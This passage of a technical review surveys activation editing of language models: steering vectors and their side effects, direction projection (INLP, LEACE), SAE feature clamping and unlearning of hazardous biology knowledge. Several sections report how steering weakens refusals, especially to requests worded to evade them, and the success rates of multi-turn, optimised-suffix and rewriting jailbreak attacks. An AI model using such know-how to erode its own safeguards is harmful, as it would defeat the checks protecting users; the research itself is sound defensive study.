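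Raj ran all three controls at 109 frozen settings, with 20 directions of each kind per setting. The learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the length-matched directions at 96% of settings, of the KL-matched ones at 84%, and of the shuffled ones at 72%. All three kinds of control had average gains near zero, which seems to conflict with the 26.5% in *SteerCheck*. The results probably differ because Raj steered each behaviour both up and down. If disturbing a model in any way makes it less sycophantic, that counts as a gain when the aim is less sycophancy and as a loss when the aim is more, so the two cancel in the average.

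A direction can pass such controls and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues tested their vector on questions where the user was wrong and on mirrored versions where the user was right, using two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector improved performance when the user was wrong, which is what a sycophancy test normally measures. In three of them, it also reduced performance when the user was right, apparently because it made the model more likely to disagree with the user.

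### Side effects on other behaviours

A researcher might think to test whether steering makes a model disagree with correct users, but most side effects have no such obvious link to the target behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore measured side effects across many behaviours at once. They defined 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, and found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each vector, they generated answers at five strengths, all below the level that produced broken text, and had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured each side effect as the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength.

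Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors tended to make answers either longer and more explanatory or terser. A safety edit that makes a model terser could make it noticeably less useful without lowering its score on any multiple-choice test.

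Cosine similarity between directions predicts these effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variation in its plain form and 23% in the best of several variants. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Raj also found cosine similarity to be a weak predictor. It had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour, and practically none with the size of that effect.

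Ong and colleagues did better by predicting how the edit would change activations in later layers. They fitted a matrix W on ordinary, unsteered text to predict activations a few layers later, and trained a linear probe r to recognise each behaviour there. The forecast for the effect of vector v on a behaviour is the dot product of Wv with that behaviour's probe. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of effects, and a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other vectors identified the largest ones more accurately.

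A forecast like this is good enough to decide which tests to run first, but not to replace them. It also covers only steering by adding a vector. A cap leaves activations unchanged at most tokens and changes them by varying amounts at the rest, so Wv would at best describe what happens when the cap acts.

### When steering weakens safety

The most worrying side effects are on safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models for traits that weren't chosen for any link to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy. They then sent the models harmful requests. Depending on the trait, the share of requests that drew unsafe answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The changes were mostly below 15 points for plain requests and much larger for requests worded to get around refusals. *Steering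 Externalities* (2026) reported weaker safety even from vectors meant only to make a model more compliant or to produce output in the JSON data format.

Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on unsafe answers. Vectors pointing towards refusal lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but the one Li and colleagues examined on harmless requests also sharply increased mistaken refusals. Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal.

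Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Li and colleagues used a handful of vectors per model and clearly harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues used about 50 vectors and a broad mix of prompts, including borderline ones. But when Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which suggests that overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of the change. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may restore the removed component. In either case, a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is poor evidence that an edit is safe.

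This damage can be avoided. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained a direction to remove from each steering vector, aiming to restore refusals of harmful requests without weakening the vector's intended effect or increasing mistaken refusals. They tested three models on seven kinds of harmful request. In Qwen2.5-14B, the original vectors raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 7.5% while keeping about 88% of the intended effect. Compared with the originals, the corrected vectors raised the rate of mistaken refusals by at most about four percentage points on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and by almost nothing on ordinary instructions.

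When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, mistaken refusals rose by 50 points, while the rate of unsafe answers fell by only about two. Optimising only to reduce harm will sacrifice ordinary usefulness, and so will choosing a strength or a limit by its safety score alone.

### How many test questions a claim needs

Suppose an edited and an unedited model answer the same n questions. The edit breaks b right answers and fixes c wrong ones, so accuracy changes by (c − b)/n. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out, and the standard error of the change is about √(b + c)/n. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which studied models compressed to save memory, calls the changed answers "flips" and recommends reporting them alongside accuracy. An edit that breaks 25 answers and fixes 25 others leaves accuracy unchanged but produces 50 flips.

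With 1,000 questions and 5% flips, the standard error is √50/1,000, or 0.71 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. The interval would be about ±4 points if the researcher treated the two runs as separate samples, each with an accuracy near 70%, instead of pairing the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for general use because it adds statistical power without requiring extra resources.

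An interval of ±1.4 points cannot support a claim that the loss is below 1 point, even if the measured loss is exactly zero. To bring the half-width down to 1 point, n has to satisfy

1.96 × √(0.05/n) ≤ 0.01,

which gives about 1,900 questions. That is the minimum, and it is not generous. An edit that truly does no damage will show a small loss about half the time by chance, and would then fail. A harmless edit needs about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of passing, and one that really costs half a point needs about 15,700. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for such calculations, which researchers can use before they run an evaluation.

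The same arithmetic explains some of the failures at Raj's 1-point budget. The final tests had 1,500 questions each for MMLU and HellaSwag and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. At 5% flips, the intervals would be about ±1.1 points for the first two and ±1.3 for ARC-Challenge, so even a setting with no measured loss would fail on all three. Settings that qualified on the selection data must have caused fewer flips or benefited from luck, which does not carry over to new questions. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this budget may partly reflect the conservative bounds. The survival rate at the 3-point budget is more informative because these margins are well below 3 points.

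A hard limit can have an advantage here. If the cap never acts during an answer and the model always picks its most likely token, the answer is identical to the unedited one. A soft addition has no such guarantee. If 1% of answers flip, about 380 questions would be enough to bring the half-width down to 1 point, although with only about four changed answers, an exact test is safer than this approximation.

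Counting ten paraphrases of one question as ten separate questions can make a confidence interval too narrow. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounting for this clustering can more than triple the standard errors, which would turn ±1.4 points into more than ±4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also compares two sets of answers from the same unedited model, where the true difference is zero, so any loss that appears there comes from the measurement procedure.

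Finding no significant loss does not show that the loss is small. If the limit changes 5% of answers on a 100-question test from right to wrong or wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about ±4.4 points, so a 3-point loss would usually go undetected. It is more useful to test whether any loss is smaller than a threshold set in advance.

### A protocol for comparing edits

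These steps apply to soft steering and hard limits alike.

1. Fix the harm measure, the capability budget and the benchmarks before running anything. Split the data into one part for choosing settings and another for the final test, and make each part large enough for the budget.

2. Match the methods on harm reduction. For example, adjust a cap, an addition and a prompt until each halves the rate of harmful answers on the selection data, then compare what they cost. Repeating this for several targets traces out the frontier. If a method cannot reach a target within the budget, report that.

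3. Report the share of harmless tokens the edit changes and the share of harmless answers with at least one changed token. Break both down by subject.

4. Run the edit along random directions matched by KL divergence. A cap that rarely acts on harmless text has almost no off-target divergence to match, so a second control matched on harmful prompts is needed to rule out general disruption there. If you also shuffle labels, report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real one.

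5. Freeze the settings, then test them on benchmarks that played no part in choosing them. Include long free-form tasks such as multi-step maths, programming and extended conversation. Add an over-refusal test, a measure of calibration error and, where the edit affects a model's manner, a test of social skill like the one Lu and colleagues used for their Assistant direction.

6. If another model judges the answers, check it against people first. The automatic judge in *SteerCheck* failed its accuracy check against three human raters, and Luo and colleagues demoted the results that depended on it.

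7. Give the number of answers broken and fixed on each benchmark, with an interval for the net change. "Any loss on MMLU is below 1 point" is a claim that others can check, and "no capability loss" is not.

8. Count degenerate text separately, meaning answers that loop, never end or make no sense. On a harmful prompt such an answer may pass as safe and inflate the benefit, while dropping it from the harmless prompts hides a cost. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and 7 of them from a single condition with 24 prompts, so for that setting the excluded answers were 29% of the result.

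## Projecting a direction out

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h subtracts h's whole component along v, which is (h · v)v when v has unit length. Repeating the subtraction changes nothing, because the component is already zero. The same formula applies to activations from a question about soup and from one about explosives. It removes the component whatever its size, whereas a cap changes only components that exceed a limit.

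Researchers usually repeat the subtraction at every layer, since later layers could otherwise write the component back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one behavioural direction this way at all 80 layers of a model, and did the same with a random direction for comparison. Removing the random direction left the behaviour intact but still changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other. Removing the chosen direction changed every answer. The changed answers may be just as good as the originals.

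A developer can also build the deletion into the weights. Each sublayer ends by multiplying its result by a matrix M and adding the product to the residual stream. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, point out that replacing M with M − vvᵀM gives the same output as subtracting the component afterwards. This takes no extra memory or time, but the deletion then applies to every input.

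Some experiments are designed in a way that hides how much projecting out a direction harms ordinary use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a direction associated with giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The edit also changed the first answer, before any objection, so the paper compares only questions that the model got right both with and without the edit. That is reasonable for studying capitulation, but it discards every question whose first answer the edit made wrong, and those errors are the ones that matter for ordinary use.

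Removing one direction usually has little effect on multiple-choice scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 MMLU questions, before and after removing a behavioural direction. Five scores changed by −0.2 to +0.7 points. The sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 74.8%. That drop is larger than the ±1.4 points expected from noise if 5% of answers flip, but it is also the worst of six results, which makes it more likely to be due to chance. The models answered with a single letter, so the test did not measure the effect on long answers.

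### Null-space projection and the random control

The technique comes from research on fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) to stop classifiers from using gender when, for example, sorting biographies by profession. A linear classifier's output depends only on an activation's components along the classifier's weight vectors. The directions perpendicular to those vectors make up its null space. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects the data onto that classifier's null space, trains a new classifier on the projected data, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

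Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the projection because one was rarely enough: a new classifier could usually find another direction that partly revealed gender. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85%. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers with BERT, an early language model, the repeated projections also lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

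In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to test what information a model uses. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information should make its predictions worse. Any large deletion might also make them worse, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

The results show why removing random directions is a necessary control. To erase syntactic dependency labels (subject, object and so on), INLP removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Almost any deletion of that size would have destroyed most of the accuracy, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT depends on syntax. The evidence was much better for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. INLP removed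 264 directions to erase them, and accuracy fell to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after removing 264 random directions.

A second control gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its last stage. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. For dependency labels it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information along with those labels.

### LEACE and why it subtracts the mean

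*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that projecting out a single direction, the difference between the two group means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean activation. The means of two groups differ along a single direction, so removing that direction is enough. INLP needed many rounds because the direction a classifier learns is generally not the one between the means.

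The same paper found the smallest edit that makes the means equal, which it named least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations used for fitting. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept with two groups, the formula reduces to

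r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore moves h along the same line as a plain projection. The difference is in how far. Plain removal sets the component along δ to a constant, while LEACE sets it to the value that a linear regression would predict from the rest of the activation.

Suppose activations have two entries, both averaging zero, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the concept changes the mean of only the first entry. Plain removal turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns it into (1.6, 2), because 0.8 times the second entry is the best linear prediction of the first. Both edits make the group means equal, but the average squared change to the activations is 2 for plain removal and 1.36 for LEACE.

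Subtracting the mean μ first eliminates a constant shift that would enlarge the edit without helping to erase the concept. The average squared shift of any such edit has two parts: one that comes from changing how activations deviate from their mean, and the squared length of the constant shift that every activation receives. Erasing the concept means removing its correlation with the activations, and adding a constant to every activation cannot affect a correlation.

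The edit can still shift the average harmless activation, because it gives harmful and harmless activations the same mean, μ. If half of the fitting data is harmful, the harmless average moves halfway towards the harmful average. A developer who cares mainly about ordinary use should fit LEACE to a realistic mixture, in which harmful text is rare, or use the harmless mean as the reference point.

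Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. These are the word-prediction accuracies after each deletion, against 94.1% for the unedited model:

| Property erased | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
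| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP failed the random control in two cases out of three. The test was slightly unfair to INLP because the control for dependency labels removed 779 random directions, enough to span all 768 dimensions and leave nothing of the activation. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed every time.

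A random direction can also be too weak a control. When an edit removes only one direction out of thousands, a random one usually contains very little of the activation, so removing almost any meaningful direction will do more damage. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this by matching its random erasures to LEACE for energy, which is roughly how much of the activation they delete. LEACE passed 8 of 11 checks of whether erasing a concept affected the tasks that depend on it and spared the others. One of the failures was uninformative because BERT scored 96.3% before the erasure, and the task was too easy to reveal a drop.

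Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can severely harm prediction if the model relies on that concept. *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech at every layer of seven language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. In the 7B LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor based only on token frequency. The form of the projection also mattered. An older method that erases the same information, but neither subtracts the mean nor allows for correlations, raised the LLaMA model's loss to 3.24.

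*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that this choice matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they do in activation editing, because methods that delete the same subspace then generally lead to different predictions. If someone instead retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation, the predictions are identical. The paper's own method, SPLICE, adds to LEACE the condition that the edit must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen task unchanged. SPLICE can erase gender while keeping the linear signal for profession, but a general-purpose assistant has no single task whose signal a developer could preserve.

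### Removing mistaken refusals

Projecting out a direction can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. Wang and colleagues used it to reduce this over-refusal in five chat models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed a true-refusal direction v from harmful and harmless prompts, and a false-refusal vector w from harmless prompts and "pseudo-harmful" ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. Each set had 128 prompts.

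The two overlap, so deleting w directly was dangerous. In Llama 2 7B it raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted from w its component along v:

w′ = w − λ(v · w)v

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to v, so deleting w′ doesn't change the projection onto v. This guarantee covers only the direct effect at the layer and token position that v came from. The edit applies at all layers and tokens, and the direction for true refusals may be different at the others. Wang and colleagues first discarded candidate vectors whose deletion changed the probabilities of the first output token by a KL divergence above 0.2, then chose among the rest by how much deleting them reduced refusals.

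| Model | OR-Bench-Hard (pseudo-harmful), % complied | Harmful prompts, % complied | MMLU, % | ARC-Challenge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 52.9 → 52.1 | 47.9 → 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 66.9 → 66.7 | 53.9 → 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 | 44.9 → 44.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 46.4 |
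| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 63.8 → 63.4 | 53.7 → 53.5 |

The gain on OR-Bench-Hard is large, but the false-refusal vector came from the same dataset. On OKTest, a separate set of safe questions, the change in compliance ranged from −1 to +6 points. Llama 2 7B complied with about five more harmful prompts out of 128, which is a small increase, but the method is meant to leave safety unchanged.

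The effect on capabilities was minimal, as Wang and colleagues say, but all ten accuracy scores in the table fell. The average loss was 0.4 points on each benchmark, and perplexity rose by at most 0.2. The consistency of the drop makes a small loss more believable than any one of these differences would alone. MMLU is also a lenient test here, because the KL filter had already excluded vectors that disturb the first token of an answer, which is nearly all of a multiple-choice answer.

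Soft steering did worse in the same paper. Adding the true-refusal vector to make Llama 2 7B safer lowered its MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores and raised its perplexity. Wang and colleagues also compared their edit with SCAN, which uses a classifier to decide how to steer each request. SCAN answered 91.8% of the safe questions in XSTest, another over-refusal benchmark, compared with 85.2% for their edit, but it scored 40.5% on MMLU, compared with 47.2%. The SCAN figures come from the original SCAN paper, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

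Lowering λ below 1 leaves some of the true-refusal component in w′, which Wang and colleagues call partial orthogonalisation. If the cosine similarity between v and w is 0.41, the value Maskey and colleagues measured, the similarity between v and w′ is 0.09 at λ = 0.8 and 0.18 at λ = 0.6. Deleting w′ therefore also weakens true refusals a little. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1, agreed to help but warned against it at 0.8, and gave instructions at 0.6. Lower values also increased compliance with harmful prompts, though much less in Llama 2 13B. For three of the other models, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0.8 and 1.

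### Cleaning a direction of capability overlap

The same subtraction can protect capabilities. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied directions associated with political censorship in open-weight models, and first removed the part of each direction v that it shared with five capabilities: maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. The procedure follows *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), which reported near-baseline performance on general benchmarks after steering an 80B model on politically sensitive topics.

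For each capability, Frank ran eight prompts through the model and recorded their mean activation and the main axis along which they varied. These ten vectors form the columns of a matrix A. A ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, then finds the combination of columns that best reproduces v, and the procedure subtracts it:

a = (AᵀA + ρI)⁻¹Aᵀv

v_clean = v − Aa

The remaining overlap, Aᵀv_clean, equals ρa, which is close to zero because Frank set ρ to 0.01. A further subtraction is meant to remove this remainder, and the result is rescaled to length one. Overlap fell from about 7% to about 0%.

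Frank considers the cleaning step conservative for DeepSeek-R1 7B, the only model with complete records of both versions. The raw and cleaned directions produced identical refusal rates at every layer, which suggests that the original direction overlapped little with the protected capabilities. Frank expects cleaning to matter more for directions that are more entangled with helpfulness. But refusal rates measure the edit's intended effect and could stay the same while maths or coding got worse. The fall to 0% is not evidence that skills were preserved either, because the procedure forces it. A direct test would compare benchmark accuracy after removing the raw direction with accuracy after removing the cleaned one.

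### When one direction is enough

Projecting out a single direction hides a binary concept from every linear classifier, provided that direction is the difference between the group means. But a language model's later layers are not linear classifiers and may still recover the concept, as the small network did after 35 rounds of INLP. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the unwanted behaviour still appeared in 9 answers in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other, even with the direction projected out of all 80 layers.

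Erasure that works over a whole dataset can also fail within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unreadable across all biographies but still readable in those of nurses, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies the constraint within each task group. A safety direction that is well hidden on average could remain readable within one subject, such as chemistry.

How much useful information is lost when a concept is erased depends largely on how strongly the concept correlates with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues varied this correlation in a dataset of tweets and erased the writer's race from a classifier that predicted sentiment. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from Black writers, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss was intended, because the classifier had been using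 race as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 75% accuracy after erasure on balanced data, so the edit must also have removed real information about sentiment. Erasing a concept that is irrelevant to the task can even improve performance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about language from representations of Swiss court summaries, which made it easier to match summaries of the same case across languages wherever matching was not already perfect.

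The clearest warning for language models comes from Qwen3-8B, which stopped refusing when Frank suppressed its political direction but gave almost no correct answers. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event (Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, for example), 20% gave a wrong date and 19% were incoherent. Frank concluded that this model stores factual knowledge along the same direction as its censorship. Cleaning did not prevent the errors, and historical knowledge was not among the five protected capabilities.

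Frank also used a stronger edit than projection-out, multiplying the subtracted component by 2 to 20. A factor of 8, for instance, leaves a component seven times the original size pointing the opposite way. This overshoot can't fully explain the wrong events, because suppressing a different direction in the same model produced none. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much damage exact removal would do. Three other models described no wrong events after losing their political direction, and accurate answers rose slightly, from 15 to 17 out of 32.

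## Clamping sparse autoencoder features

A developer can also edit activations through a sparse autoencoder, by picking a feature that seems to represent refusal or dangerous biology and fixing, or "clamping", its value. In most experiments, clamping a feature on every input has made the model noticeably worse in ordinary use. Clamping it only on relevant inputs has worked better.

### Encoding, clamping and the reconstruction error

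For an activation h, the encoder's list of feature values f and the decoder's reconstruction ĥ are

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b, and the function σ makes most of the values zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a σ with a learned threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold stay unchanged, and the rest become zero. Another common choice keeps only the k largest values. Training penalises the difference between h and ĥ and the number of active features.

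To clamp feature i to a value c, a program replaces f_i with c and decodes the edited list. This moves the reconstruction by (c − f_i)w_i, where w_i is the feature's direction, a column of W_dec. But the reconstruction was never exactly h, and passing it to the next layer discards the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Adding the error back gives

h′ = h + (c − f_i)w_i,

so that only the clamp changes the activation.

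Suppose the SAE represents the earlier example, h = (2, 6, 3), with two features. One has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 5.5, and the other has direction (0, 0, 1) and value 3. With no bias term, the reconstruction is (3.3, 4.4, 3). Replacing h with this reconstruction moves the activation by about 2.1, even if the developer clamps nothing. If the developer adds the reconstruction error back, clamping the first feature to 10 gives (4.7, 9.6, 3), which is h plus 4.5 times the feature's direction.

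The clamp value c largely determines which tokens change. A typical feature is zero at nearly every token, so clamping it to 10 adds almost the same vector everywhere, much like soft steering. Clamping it to zero changes only the tokens where the feature was active.

Leaving out the reconstruction error can be costly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, measure this cost as the share of prediction loss recovered:

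(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the score is 98%, but the extra 0.2 in loss raises perplexity by 22%.

The share of an activation's variance that the SAE explains can also be a poor guide to how much the SAE harms the model's predictions. When He and colleagues doubled the target number of active features from 80 to 160 in Qwen3-1.7B, explained variance barely changed, but the model's predictions generally improved. Reconstructing the residual stream did little damage in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and gradually less after that.

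In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured how reconstruction alone affected Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Leaving out the reconstruction error could therefore lower MMLU accuracy by about two points before any features are clamped.

Adding the error back has a drawback, because the error can contain part of the concept the edit is meant to change. Karvonen and colleagues add it back in some tests, but not in one that tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the language spoken there. Including the error often lowered the score on that test by about 0.02.

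### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues used a single prompt to find candidates for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Of the 24,576 features in a sparse autoencoder at layer 6, 52 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped these features to 12, one at a time, and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a dataset of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised as role-play or research. Clamping feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%.

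They then ran larger tests with this feature clamped to 10 and to 12, adding the reconstruction error back. The table also includes the runner-up, feature 20528, and a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content.

| Setting | Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
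| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 34.4% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

At 10, the clamp raised refusals of safe Wild Guard prompts slightly more than refusals of unsafe ones. Raising it from 10 to 12 was a much worse tradeoff, adding 5 points of unsafe refusals and 28 points of safe ones while lowering scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The choice of feature probably contributed to these results, because it was based only on unsafe refusals. Another feature, 20528, caused far fewer mistaken refusals on Wild Guard, although it also lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

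O'Brien and colleagues found no refused benchmark questions, so refusals do not explain the lost accuracy. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects such as maths that have little to do with safety. The edited model chose option C far more often than the unedited one. The system prompt hardly affected accuracy, but it caused more mistaken refusals on XSTest than either clamp.

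O'Brien and colleagues also tested conversations in which another model works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 55.9% to 42.7% with the clamp at 10 and to 32.6% with it at 12. These figures are hard to compare with prompting, because the same system prompt gave an average of 29.4% in one run and 71.2% in another. The researchers attribute that gap to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge.

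Weaker clamps reduced benchmark accuracy less and still stopped some attacks. One type of attack uses an optimiser to find text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With both refusal features clamped to 4, its success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. But against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, clamping feature 22373 to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. Clamping the feature to 12 lowered it to 10.0%.

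Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Raising the clamp on one refusal feature from 2 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 76.5% to 82.2%. But accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and from 76.6% to 7.1% on GSM8K, a test of multi-step maths. Accuracy also fell more on multi-step maths than on multiple-choice questions in Raj's tests of soft steering.

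### Is the damage specific to refusal?

When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini, accuracy sometimes fell further than it did with the refusal feature. The model also brought philosophy into unrelated answers, and in one it named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the damage comes from strong feature edits in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

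Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It used soft steering, adding a multiple of each feature's direction instead of clamping the feature. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well at strengths from −5 to 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range should have varied more if the damage depended mainly on a feature's meaning. However, estimates from ten sampled answers per question were noisy, so the study could have missed small losses within the range.

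Even moderate strengths had off-target effects, and a feature's label did not reliably predict what strengthening it would do. When Anthropic raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, measured gender bias increased by 10% and age bias by 13%. Strengthening a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

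Some off-target effects were beneficial. Strengthening a feature for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of one test without lowering accuracy on it, though a developer could only discover this by running the test.

Clamping a feature near its natural level avoids extreme values but may achieve little. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped hazard features to their average value across cases the model had correctly identified, or to twice that value. The paper concludes that such methods cannot correct a model's errors, even when its activations represent the relevant information almost perfectly.

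### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

Clamping can also suppress knowledge in a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using two Gemma models with about 2 billion weights each. Their test set was WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options.

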